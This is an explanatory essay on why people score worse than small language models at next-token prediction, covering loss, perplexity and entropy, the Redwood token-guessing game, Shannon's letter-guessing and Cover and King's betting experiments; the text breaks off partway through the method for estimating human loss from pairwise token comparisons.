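# Why people predict the next token worse than small language models, and what that says about capability

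## What next-token prediction is and how it is scored

A language model is a computer system that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for everything that could come next. Developers build one by feeding a neural network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusting the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that whatever actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. The first stage of training consists entirely of this exercise, which is called next-token prediction. The assistants that people chat with have gone through further stages of training.

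People can also try next-token prediction, but they do it poorly. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people predicted worse than models with about a billion parameters, which is small when the largest models have trillions. Yet people write more coherent text than GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose largest version also has about a billion parameters, and they are far better at nearly everything else people use text for.

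It is odd that people predict the next token worse than small language models, because prediction seems to require abilities in which people are ahead. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the standard textbook of the field, gives examples of blanks to fill, such as the square root of 4 and the author of *A Room of One's Own*. The first takes arithmetic and the second takes literary knowledge, so one would expect the better predictor to be more capable. Whether the result should trouble anyone depends on what the score measures and on the details of the scoring.

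### Tokens and predictive distributions

Before a model receives any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, often with the space attached, but this varies by language. One German sentence in Jurafsky and Martin has 12 words and 27 tokens. The tokenizer uses a fixed list of tokens called the vocabulary, and GPT-2's has about 50,000 entries.

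The context is the text so far. From it, the model outputs a predictive distribution, which is a set of probabilities, one for each entry in the vocabulary, that add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

During scoring, the predictor always has the true text up to the current point. If the next token was "your" and the model favoured "all", the model still gets "your" as context for the following prediction, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. When a model generates text, it draws a token from its distribution, appends it to the context and repeats, so each token it draws stays in the context for later predictions.

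### Loss and perplexity

Each prediction is scored by the surprisal of the token that came next, which is minus log2 of the probability the predictor gave it. A token given probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The score doesn't depend on how the predictor divided the remaining probability among the other 49,999 candidates.

Take the context "The kettle is" and suppose that the text goes on "on the stove" and a full stop, with these (invented) probabilities:

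| Token that came next | Probability given to it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| on | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| the | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| stove | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| full stop | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The loss is the average surprisal, here 7 bits over 4 tokens, or 1.75 bits per token. In general, for a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log2 p(token i, given the tokens before it).

The surprisals of successive tokens add because their probabilities multiply. The model gave the whole continuation a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/128, so its surprisal is −log2(1/128) = 7 bits. Likewise, when a tokenizer cuts a word into three tokens, the word's surprisal is the sum of the three tokens' surprisals.

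Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss, so in this example it is 2^1.75, or about 3.4. This means that, on average, the predictor was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 3.4 tokens. A predictor that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. One that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 15.6 bits and a perplexity of 50,000.

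Programmers often compute the loss with natural logarithms, which gives it in nats instead of bits. The two units differ only by a constant factor, as The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* points out. The loss above is 1.21 nats, and e^1.21 is again about 3.4.

The logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A token that the predictor gave a one-in-a-thousand chance adds about 10 bits to the loss, as much as ten tokens given a one-in-two chance, and a token given no chance makes the loss infinite. A good predictor therefore has to keep a little probability on many unlikely tokens, in about the right proportions.

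### Entropy and reducible loss

No predictor can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next token. A perfect predictor, whose probabilities exactly matched the true frequencies, would still have some loss, which is called the entropy of the text. Any loss above the entropy is called reducible loss.

Suppose that in some context two words are equally likely and nothing else can follow. A perfect predictor gives each a probability of 0.5 and loses 1 bit whichever occurs. A predictor that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 loses 0.15 bits when the first word occurs and 3.32 bits when the second does, for an average of about 1.74. Of this, 1 bit is entropy, which is unavoidable, and the other 0.74 comes from having the probabilities wrong. A predictor that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 loses on average only 0.03 bits more than the perfect one, so the extra loss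 grows much faster than the error in the probabilities.

The general formula, with P for the true distribution and Q for the predictor's, is

loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q),

where H(P) is the entropy and D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log2(P/Q) over what really occurs. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. It follows that a predictor can't gain on average by reporting probabilities other than the true ones, and that training which lowers the loss is lowering the divergence, because the entropy belongs to the text and stays where it is.

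Nobody knows the entropy of real text. A long context typically occurs only once, with one continuation, so we can't count how often each token follows it. We can still rank predictors by their loss on the same text. If one has a loss of 3 bits and another 4, the second has exactly 1 bit more reducible loss, because the entropy is the same for both and cancels when we subtract. But we need an estimate of the entropy to judge how close a person or a model comes to perfect prediction. If the entropy is 2 bits, the second predictor has twice the reducible loss of the first, and if it is 2.9 bits, eleven times.

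The entropy also depends on how much preceding text the predictor gets. More context can lower it but never raise it, which is why The Gradient recommends reporting the context length with any loss.

### From characters to tokens

Much of the older work on the predictability of English measures it in bits per character. If a token averages 4.5 characters, the loss per token in bits is 4.5 times the bits per character, and the perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that loss. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Those bounds convert to 2.7 and 5.85 bits per token, or perplexities of roughly 7 and 60.

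Converting bits per character to perplexity widens the range, because the number of characters per token is in the exponent. A factor of about two in bits per character becomes a factor of about nine in perplexity. The result is also rough, because Shannon's alphabet had only 26 letters and the space, while tokens also cover capitals, digits and punctuation.

Average token length also depends on the tokenizer. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) gives averages on one collection of Wikipedia articles of 4.55 bytes per token for GPT-2's tokenizer and 3.69 for that of Llama 2, a model from Meta. (A byte is one character in plain English text.) If two models used these two tokenizers and both needed exactly 1 bit per byte, their perplexities would be about 23 and 13, even though they predicted the text equally well. Perplexities per token are comparable only between predictors that use the same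 tokens.

The usual remedy is bits per byte, which is the loss in bits per token divided by the bytes per token. *zip2zip* (2025), which changes a model's vocabulary while the model is running, similarly converts perplexity per token to perplexity per byte by raising it to the power of 1/(bytes per token).

Bits per byte is fairer but not perfectly neutral, partly because several token sequences can often produce the same string. The string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences, but the ordinary loss counts only the one the tokenizer produces, so it comes out somewhat too high. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) computed both figures for four models, and the character-based figure was lower each time.

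Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that vocabulary size alone can also change a model's score in bits per byte. Models that have learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary should all tie under a neutral measure. They don't, because a larger vocabulary raises the bits per token and lowers the tokens per byte, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, these models score best with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens. The cleanest comparison gives every predictor, human or machine, the same text in the same tokens.

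### Top-1 accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is how often the predictor's single best guess is the token that came next. It is much easier to collect from people than a full distribution, because they can name one guess but can't write out 50,000 probabilities. It ignores everything in the predictor's probability distribution except which token ranked first.

Because of this, accuracy and loss can rank two predictors in opposite orders. For example, suppose two predictors are scored on the same ten tokens. The first always gives its top token a probability of 0.99. It is right for six tokens and gives the actual token 0.001 for the other four. The second always gives its top token 0.5. It is right for five tokens and gives the actual token 0.1 for the other five.

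| | Top-1 accuracy | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold predictor | 60% | 4.0 bits | 16 |
| Cautious predictor | 50% | 2.2 bits | 4.5 |

The bold predictor wins on accuracy and loses badly on loss, nearly all of it from four confident misses.

Smaller changes can also move one score with little or no effect on the other. If a predictor raises the probability of the right token from 0.001 to 0.01, its log loss on that token falls by 3.3 bits, but its accuracy stays the same as long as it still gives some other token a higher probability. If it raises the probability from 0.49 to 0.51 and the right token becomes the most probable, its top guess changes from wrong to right, but its log loss falls by less than 0.06 bits.

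Even a perfect predictor can have imperfect accuracy. With the two equally likely words, it is right half the time. A predictor that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same accuracy, but its average loss is 0.74 bits higher.

Developers have a practical reason to train on the loss rather than on accuracy. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that improves the score. A small step usually leaves every best guess unchanged, so accuracy gives no direction to move in, whereas the loss responds to any change in the probability of the right token. Raschka makes this point about image classifiers in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, where the aim is accuracy and the loss is a stand-in that "more or less" tracks it. With language models, too, people rarely want a low loss for its own sake.

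### Capability, base models and post-training

People mostly want capability, meaning success at tasks judged by their outcome, such as a correct answer, working code or a coherent text. Judging by outcome is more forgiving than the loss when several wordings are acceptable. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" all correctly answer the question of what the capital of France is, but a predictor scored on a text that contains the third must put probability on that wording to score well. Judging by outcome is stricter when a small error ruins the result. A program with a single wrong character may not run, even if every other token in it was an excellent prediction.

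The choice of model also matters. Pretraining, which is training on next-token prediction alone, produces a base model that continues text. A base model can answer questions to some extent because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. Jurafsky and Martin note that after "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and a marker for the answer, a good base model will give "Charles" a high probability.

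Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into instruction tuning, preference alignment and reinforcement learning. In instruction tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but in a collection of instructions and good responses. Preference alignment trains it to produce whichever of two responses human or machine judges preferred. Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards it for correctly solving problems with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and logic.

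After those last two stages, the model's probabilities are no longer tuned purely to match the frequencies of text, so its loss on a random web page isn't a fair test of what it was trained for. Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with base models, from GPT-2 up to GPT-3, but the assistants whose answers and code people now admire are post-trained. Someone who compares a person with a base model on prediction and with an assistant on capability is using two different systems, and may see a relation between prediction and capability that neither system has.

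## People against models at guessing the next token

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and Lawrence Chan built a website where people could guess the next token, as a language model does. They described the results in a blog post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, and then, with Euan McLean, in a paper released as a preprint in December 2022. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in 2024. It included extra analysis that reviewers had asked for, which weakened the result somewhat, so the 2024 version is the better source.

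### The game and its result

A player read part of a passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of English web pages, and typed the token they thought most likely to come next. The website then showed the actual next token, and the player guessed the one after it. For example, if the passage began "The kettle is" and the next token was "on", a player who typed "boiling" was wrong and went on to guess what follows "The kettle is on". Researchers also score models on predictions made from the true text, so people and models were tested the same way in this respect.

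The game recorded only a best guess, so it yields a top-1 accuracy and no loss. (The same paper estimated people's loss with a second game, in which players judged between pairs of tokens.)

Sixty people played, making 18,530 guesses in total. They were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, the AI safety lab where most of the work was done, or members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. They earned $30 an hour. They guessed right 29% of the time. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in 2020, guessed right 56% of the time on the same text, so more than half of the tokens could be guessed.

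More surprisingly, GPT-Neo-125M beat all 60 players. It is an open model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3.

With this many guesses, chance can't explain a gap of 27 points. Individual scores are much noisier. Twenty-two players made fewer than 50 guesses, and even after 50, a score can easily be 13 points too high or too low. But these players didn't lower the average much, because the other 38 averaged 30%.

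Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that people don't quickly get much better with practice. That conclusion is reasonable, but the scores are weak evidence for it because each one averages all of a player's guesses. Someone who rose steadily from 25% to 35% over 500 guesses would finish with 30%, the same score as someone who stayed at 30% throughout. Neither the post nor the paper reports early and late guesses separately. The paper's discussion section mentions one to two hours of practice rather than five, so it's unclear how long a typical serious player spent.

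The players' numbers are the same in all three versions, but the models' numbers aren't. In the 2022 post, GPT-3 scored 49%, and the smallest model was a 125-million-parameter model from Meta's Fairseq toolkit. One player beat the Fairseq model, but that player had made only 70 guesses, so luck is a likely explanation. In the December 2022 preprint, GPT-3 scored 56%, and the smallest model was Ada, a version of GPT-3 with an estimated 350 million parameters. The 2024 version kept the 56% and replaced the smaller GPT-3 models with open ones: GPT-Neo-125M (a different model from the Fairseq one), GPT-Neo-1.3B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The paper doesn't explain why GPT-3's score rose by seven points, but the change hardly matters for the comparison with people, since the gap is 20 points even with the lower score.

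### Invisible tokens and unfamiliar ones

The players had some handicaps that have little to do with predicting text. The website gave them no way to enter invisible tokens, such as line breaks, or the halves of some unusual characters that the tokenizer splits in two. These made up 6.3% of the questions and were left out of the analysis, so they didn't count against the players.

The tokenizer caused a bigger problem. The players had to guess GPT-2's tokens, but they hadn't studied how its tokenizer splits text. The website stopped them from entering strings that aren't tokens, which helped only partly. A player who is sure that the next word is the surname Kowalczyk still has to know whether the first token is "K", "Kow" or something else, because the tokenizer probably splits such a rare name into pieces. A model doesn't have this problem because it was trained on text split by the tokenizer.

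To see how much this mattered, the paper also scored everyone on whole words only. It kept a token if it began with a space, contained only letters after that, and came before another token that began with a space. The last condition removes tokens that are only the first piece of a longer word. About 62% of the tokens passed, and on these the gap between people and models was considerably smaller.

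The players must have guessed less than about 47% of the whole words correctly. They got 29% of all tokens right, and whole words made up 62% of the tokens, so they would have reached 47% only if they had missed every other token, but they surely got some commas and word endings too.

Shlegeris and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the change comes from tokenization and how much from the filter itself. People may simply prefer to guess whole words. A player who guesses only whole words fails on every comma and word fragment, and the filter removes exactly those failures. The player's score goes up without any better predictions, because the filter has in effect used the answers to decide which questions count.

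The other worry is that the filter often drops rare names, because they are split into several tokens. Models have learned more than any person could about how often such names appear in text. If this knowledge accounted for part of their lead, the filter removed a real strength of the models along with the players' handicap.

The filter also removes any word just before a comma or a full stop, because punctuation doesn't begin with a space. In "the kettle is on the stove.", it removes "stove". The filtered text therefore lacks the last word of most sentences, which the paper doesn't discuss. It's hard to say whether this helps people or the models.

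A cleaner test would score words from the start. People would type any word they liked, and the model's probability for that word would be the product of its probabilities for the word's tokens. The way the tokenizer splits words would not favor either side.

### Whether the models had seen the text before

The models might have had an unfair advantage if their training text included the passages in the game. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection that may contain some of the same OpenWebText passages. A model predicts memorized text better than fresh text of the same kind. So the researchers compared accuracy on the part of the Pile the models had trained on with accuracy on the part held out from training, using the first 256 tokens of 1,024 random passages.

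| Model | Accuracy on training text | Accuracy on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 57.9% | 58.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so there is no sign that memorization raised the models' accuracy. In the same check, all three models had a lower perplexity on the training text, for example 12.9 against 17.8 for GPT-Neo-1.3B. But the margin on the 17.8 is nearly 8, larger than the difference, and the game scored only best guesses, not perplexity. The check didn't include GPT-3, so there is a little doubt about the 56% but none about the small models.

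In the table, GPT-J is about 10 points more accurate than GPT-Neo-125M, the smallest model, and has 48 times as many parameters. The players scored 29%, roughly 19 points below GPT-Neo-125M. That gap is only approximate because the two scores come from different texts, but people seem to be further behind GPT-Neo-125M than it is behind GPT-J.

### How small a model still beats people

Roger, who did most of the analysis, later wrote that the original results were "slightly overstated". He said tokenization was a big reason for the players' poor scores, a firmer claim than the one in the paper, and he thought the overlap with the training text had a small effect.

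He also changed his mind about GPT-2-small, the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Roger writes that he no longer thinks this model "is not clearly worse than humans" at the task, but he more likely meant that he no longer thinks people are clearly worse than the model. This would fit with "slightly overstated" and with the smaller gap on whole words. Taken literally, his sentence suggests that people are clearly better, which nothing in the paper supports. GPT-Neo-125M is almost the same size, and it beat every player before the filter.

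He was still sure that somewhat larger models predict better than people. He thought people "get crushed" by the smallest base models used in practice to generate text, such as StableLM-1.6B, Stability AI's 1.6-billion-parameter model.

The published versions name different models too, sometimes within a single paper:

| Source | What it claims about small models |
|---|---|
| 2022 post | Fairseq-125M beat all players but one |
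| 2022 preprint | GPT-3 Ada (350 million) beat all players |
| 2024 paper, abstract | People are consistently worse than GPT-Neo-1.3B or GPT-2-large |
| 2024 paper, results | GPT-Neo-125M beat all players |
| 2024 paper, discussion | People are worse than models the size of GPT-2-small, but with enough practice some may beat GPT-2-small and GPT-Neo-1.3B |
| Roger's later comment | People are clearly worse than StableLM-1.6B; GPT-2-small is in doubt |

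Oddly, the abstract names GPT-2-large, which isn't among the models listed in the paper's descriptions of its two experiments. The abstract and the discussion can still both be right, because the abstract is about the people who played and the discussion is about what others might manage after a lot of practice.

Roger's comment is harder to reconcile with the discussion, since StableLM-1.6B is barely larger than GPT-Neo-1.3B. But StableLM-1.6B came out about three years later, after developers had learned to get better predictions from small models, so it is probably stronger. He may also have been thinking of people without practice.

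The evidence is therefore solid that models of a billion parameters or more predict the next token better than untrained people do. At around 100 million parameters, whether the model or the person does better depends on whether one counts all tokens or only whole words.

### The practice objection

One reader of the post compared the token game with Go. People call AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, superhuman by comparing it with players who trained for years and were the best of a large population. The people who played the token game had at most a few hours of practice and weren't chosen for talent, so by the standard of Go, the experiment shows only that models beat beginners.

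The authors agreed that it would be interesting to see how good people would get if token prediction were a competitive sport. They guessed that the best people would still be worse than GPT-3, and they weren't sure about GPT-2. The post said that a few more hours of practice might let people consistently beat the small models of 2017, but not modern ones. The 2024 paper went further and said that some people might beat GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model about ten times the size of the smallest one in the game, but that they were very unlikely to beat substantially larger models. Neither estimate is based on an experiment.

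The comparison with Go isn't perfect, because a beginner at Go knows nothing about the game, whereas an adult who plays the token game has been reading for decades. The players lacked experience with the format, and the whole-word filter already removes part of that disadvantage. But ordinary reading never involves naming the next word and then being told whether the guess was right.

Another reader made the more radical objection that much of the brain learns by predicting what the senses will deliver next, so people's brains may be excellent at predicting text in a way that a game about typing tokens doesn't measure. If GPT-3 were connected to a robot body and had to play the game by looking at a screen and pressing keys, it would do terribly without further training, and no one would conclude that it is bad at predicting text.

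Someone else replied that this argument would discredit every contest between people and machines. AlphaGo would also have struggled if it had needed to recognize the board through a camera and move the stones itself, yet we still call it better than people at Go. They granted that the brain might contain a predictor as good as GPT-3 that isn't connected to what people say and type, but this is only a possibility.

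The argument for a hidden predictor can't be used to dismiss the game's result, because it assumes that skill and prediction go together, which the game calls into question. The argument is that people are better than GPT-3 at writing, mathematics and so on, and that if such skills grow out of prediction, people must be good at prediction.

Commenters on the post suggested testing the effect of practice by having people play for several days, measuring how much each doubling of practice time adds to their accuracy, and extrapolating. The result would depend heavily on the gain per doubling. If each doubling added 3 points, a player who starts at 29% after five hours would need nine doublings to reach GPT-3's 56%, or about 2,600 hours, which is a serious hobby for a few years. If each doubling added 1 point, the same player would need 27 doublings, or about 670 million hours, which is more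 than 76,000 years. The seven players who made over 500 guesses did no better than the others, which hints that the gain is small, but seven averages aren't enough to estimate it.

### Podcasts and missing words

Shlegeris and colleagues name a neuroscience paper by Goldstein and colleagues (2022) as the closest earlier work to their own. In that study, 50 people predicted the transcript of a podcast with 28% accuracy, and GPT-2 reached 36%.

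The people's score is almost the same as the 29% in the token game, but the model's lead is only 8 points instead of 27. Part of the difference must be because GPT-2 is weaker than GPT-3. The text probably matters too. A podcast transcript is speech, with little of the formatting and stock wording of web pages, which models learn well. Shlegeris and colleagues object that one transcript isn't representative of English internet text, and that's fair if the question is how well people do the task that models train on. But web text also favors the models, and the podcast result suggests that their lead shrinks on other kinds of text.

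Owens and colleagues (1997) tested eight people on restoring a missing word and compared them with an n-gram model, a simple language model that counts how often each word follows a given short sequence of words. The people got 26% right. They could also see the words after the gap, which should make the task much easier. For example, far fewer words fit "She put the … on the stove to boil" than could follow "She put the".

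These eight people still did slightly worse than the players of the token game, probably in part because Owens and colleagues asked for whole words. Many tokens are commas or the ends of words, and the end of a long word is easy to guess once its beginning is on the screen. The texts differed too. Because the tasks weren't the same, the closeness of the three human scores (26%, 28% and 29%) must be partly coincidence. The studies do support the conclusion that people who make one guess at ordinary text are wrong much more often than they are right.

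### Later work

No contest since 2024 seems to have used current base models, trained its players or scored both sides on words. The models in the token game date from 2020 and 2021, and base models have since become better predictors, so the gap between them and untrained people has presumably grown, though nobody appears to have measured it.

*Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024) comes closest to a direct comparison between people and a model. The study recruited 13 English speakers online, showed them stories up to a certain point and asked them to write the next clause. Seven of them worked on 14 clauses and the other six on 17. For 23 of the 31 clauses, at least one person, and usually two to four, predicted correctly. ChatGPT correctly predicted some clauses that no person did.

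Guessing the next clause is a better test for people than guessing the next token, because it depends more on what is happening in the story and not at all on the tokenizer. A commenter on the token game's post had suggested that tests on longer stretches of text would be fairer to people. But 31 clauses is a very small sample, and ChatGPT is a post-trained assistant, so the study doesn't show how people compare with a base model.

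Most recent work comparing people's guesses with models' probabilities has a different purpose. It uses the cloze task, in which people supply the next or missing word of a sentence. The share of people who give a word is its cloze probability. *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (2024) compared cloze probabilities with those of GPT-2 and two other models, and found that the models gave people's answers probabilities far below their cloze probabilities. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) made a similar comparison across Pythia, a family of base models of different sizes trained on the same text.

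These studies measure how closely a model's answers match people's, so a model that predicted real text perfectly could do badly. The results therefore don't show whether people or models are better at guessing the next token.

Cloze answers help explain why one person's single guess is so often wrong. *Learning to vary* (2025), which trains models to reproduce the variety in people's answers, lists 35 answers from a group of 39 people to "There are now rumblings that". They include 19 different words. The most common is "are", with six, then "can" with four, and "sound" and "shake" with three each. Some people evidently took "that" to introduce a rumour, and others took the rumblings to be noises that shake something. Even if the text had continued with "are", only about one person in six would have guessed it.

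Oh and Linzen (2026) treat it as settled that current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers do. Their evidence comes from how people read rather than from a guessing task, so it at least doesn't depend on whether anyone has practised typing tokens.

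## Estimating a person's loss in bits

The token game measured people's accuracy but not their loss, which models are trained to minimize. A person's loss is much harder to measure, because nobody can write out 50,000 probabilities for every token of a text. Asking people only for the probability of the token that came next would give the answer away.

Researchers have therefore asked people for something simpler, such as a series of guesses, a bet or a choice between two tokens, and calculated the bits from the answers. Some of these methods give a range for the entropy of the text, while others give the loss of the people who took part.

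### Guessing each letter until right

Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter came from a guessing game. A person guessed each letter of a passage in turn, trying until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In a passage beginning "There is no reverse on a motorcycle", the person needed 15 guesses for the first "r" of "reverse" and 17 for the "v", but only five for the last four letters together. The person guessed 79 of the passage's 102 letters and spaces on the first try.

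The numbers of guesses a person needs for each letter contain the same information as the text. An exact copy of the person, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could recover the text from the numbers alone. Given 1, 1, 1, 5, the copy would take their first guess for each of the first three letters and their fifth guess for the fourth. So we can learn how unpredictable the text is by measuring how unpredictable the numbers are.

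Let q(1) be the share of letters that took one guess, q(2) the share that took two, and so on. Shannon proved that, for someone who always guesses in the best possible order,

Σ i × (q(i) − q(i+1)) × log2 i ≤ entropy per letter ≤ −Σ q(i) × log2 q(i).

Suppose 80% of letters took one guess, 10% took two and 10% took three. The upper bound is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.92 bits. In the lower bound, the terms for one and two guesses are zero, because log2 1 is zero and q(2) equals q(3). The lower bound is therefore the term for three guesses, 3 × 0.1 × 1.585, or about 0.48 bits.

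Each bound is the entropy of a text that would produce exactly these shares. The entropy is 0.92 bits if every letter is equally hard, with chances of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three candidates. It is 0.48 bits if 70% of the letters are certain and the other 30% each have three equally likely candidates. Real text lies somewhere in between, since letters are harder to guess at the beginning of a word than at the end. We can't tell where from the counts, because they don't include how sure the person was.

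For his main estimate, Shannon took 100 short passages at random from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. The person could consult a dictionary and tables of common letters, letter pairs and words. With 14 preceding letters, the bounds were 1.2 and 2.1 bits. A similar test with 100 preceding letters gave the well-known bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits. In that test, the person got 80 of the 100 letters on the first guess.

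A hundred letters is a small sample for each context length, so the estimates are noisy. The upper bound was 2.2 bits with five preceding letters and 2.8 with six, although an extra letter can't make the text less predictable. Shannon warned that the sampling error was considerable, and smoothed the counts before calculating the bounds.

Later accounts disagree about who did the guessing. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, report that Shannon's wife was his only subject. Others add Barnard Oliver, a colleague. Shannon refers only to "the subject", though in the acknowledgments he thanks Mary Shannon and B. M. Oliver for help with the experimental work. He calls one result typical of "a good subject", which suggests that more than one person tried the game, but his main table seems to come from one person, whom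 he doesn't identify.

Neither bound is the person's own loss, which could be above or below 1.3 bits. The upper bound is the loss of an imaginary predictor that ranks the letters as the person did and always gives letters of the same rank the same probability. This predictor is right on average about how often the first guess succeeds, which a real person might not be. But it can't be more confident about the end of a word than about the beginning, as a real person could.

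The upper bound on the text's entropy holds even if the person guesses badly, because bad guessing only makes the guess numbers less predictable. The lower bound is guaranteed only for an ideal guesser, but Shannon said that some rough calculations had made him reasonably confident in it.

Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, tried to narrow the range by having a text-compression program play the game. The program calculates probabilities, so he could compute its true loss and see where it fell between the two bounds. After 10,000 letters of a Thomas Hardy novel, the loss was 91% of the way from the lower bound to the upper one. After all 731,000 letters, it was 63%. Mahoney assumed that a predictor who also understood words and grammar would be below 60%, and concluded that the entropy of English is at most about 1.1 bits per letter. But his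 program looked only at the last five letters, so he was extrapolating from a crude predictor to a very good one.

### Betting on the next letter

*A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (Cover and King, 1978) replaced the guesses with bets, which do record how sure a person is. A player starts with one unit of capital and divides all of it among the 27 symbols. The stake on the symbol that comes next pays 27 for 1, and the player loses the rest. The player then bets the new capital on the following symbol in the same way.

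Someone who puts half the capital on the right letter ends the round with 13.5 units. If they then put a third of that on the next right letter, they have 121.5. In general, the capital S after n letters is 27 to the power of n, times the fractions that the player staked on the letters that came up. Taking logarithms gives

loss = log2 27 − (1/n) × log2 S.

In this example, the loss is 4.75 − 6.92/2, or 1.29 bits per letter. This is also the average of the two surprisals, 1 bit for the bet of one half and 1.58 bits for the bet of one third. A player does best in the long run by betting in proportion to the probabilities, so the bets should match the player's beliefs. Unlike Shannon's bounds, this result is the player's own loss, calculated the same way as a model's.

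In one experiment, 12 people bet on 75 letters from the Jefferson biography. Ren and colleagues report individual losses of 1.29 to 1.90 bits per letter. Everyone had the same passage, so the spread comes from differences between the bettors. Over a token of 4.5 letters, the best and worst bettors differ by 2.7 bits. In a second experiment, two people bet on 220 letters from a psychology book and lost 1.26 and 1.30 bits per letter.

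Later writers usually quote a single figure for the group of 12, but not always the same one. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, gives 1.34 bits, which comes from averaging the bettors' winnings. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, give 1.25 bits, which comes from combining the bets into one.

Averaging the winnings makes the group look much better than its typical member, because winnings grow exponentially with skill and the best bettor contributes most of the total. The best bettor's loss was 1.29 bits. If the other 11 had ended with nothing, the average capital would be a twelfth of the best bettor's, which would raise the estimated loss by log2 12 divided by 75, or 0.05 bits, to 1.34. The plain average of the 12 losses was about 1.6 bits.

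The people in this experiment spent around five hours each on the 75 letters, or four minutes per letter. Few people would do this for long, and 75 letters is only about 17 tokens.

Mahoney also objects that people bet too much on unlikely events, so their losses come out higher than their knowledge warrants. Suppose a letter is 95% certain, but a player stakes only 80% on it and splits the rest among the other letters in proportion to their probabilities. This caution adds an average of 0.14 bits to the player's loss, which is a lot when the whole estimate is about 1.3 bits. The excess is a problem for estimating the entropy of English. In a comparison with models, though, it is fair to count it against the player, because models also lose bits when their probabilities are off.

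### Shannon's game with 683 players

Ren and colleagues tried to run the betting game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, but most players gave up because setting odds on 27 symbols for every letter was too tedious. Shannon's game worked better, and 683 people made 172,954 predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. To keep players from getting bored, the researchers limited each one to as many guesses as the sentence had letters.

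The players' first guesses were right less than 20% of the time on the first letter of a sentence and nearly 80% of the time after about 100 letters, which matches Shannon's test. The upper bound fell as the context grew and reached 1.41 bits at 70 letters. Beyond that, too few players were left for the figures to be reliable.

To check how far a small experiment might go wrong, the researchers also drew random sets of 100 sessions and estimated the upper bound from each set. Nine out of ten estimates fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits, and the average was 0.07 bits lower than with sets of 1,000. Small samples tend to miss the rare letters that take very many guesses, which makes the text look more predictable. Shannon's 1.3 bits came from 100 letters, so it could easily be off by 0.1 or more. Ren and colleagues also list earlier repeats of his game with one to eight people, which gave upper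 bounds of about 1.6 bits or higher.

Their headline figure, however, is 1.22 bits. They kept only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per letter, reasoning that entropy depends on the best possible prediction. But choosing sessions by their results also selects for easy sentences and lucky guesses. It would select for cheating too, since the researchers couldn't stop players from searching for a sentence online. The 1.41 figure better describes the people who played and is probably a safer upper bound.

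### Comparing two tokens at a time

All of these experiments used letters. In their second game, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated people's loss on tokens, so that they could compare it directly with models' loss. Each round showed a passage of at most 120 tokens from OpenWebText and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from GPT-2-small. The player said how likely each candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 1%, 99% and the multiples of 10% from 10% to 90%.

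An answer of 80% to 20% means that the player finds one token four times as likely as the other. If the player compared the real token with every other token in the vocabulary, these ratios would determine the probability that the player gives to the real token. Call the real token y, let h(x) be the probability that the player would give to any token x, and let r(x) = h(x)/h(y). The player's probabilities add up to 1, so the ratios for all the tokens, including y itself, add up to 1/h(y).

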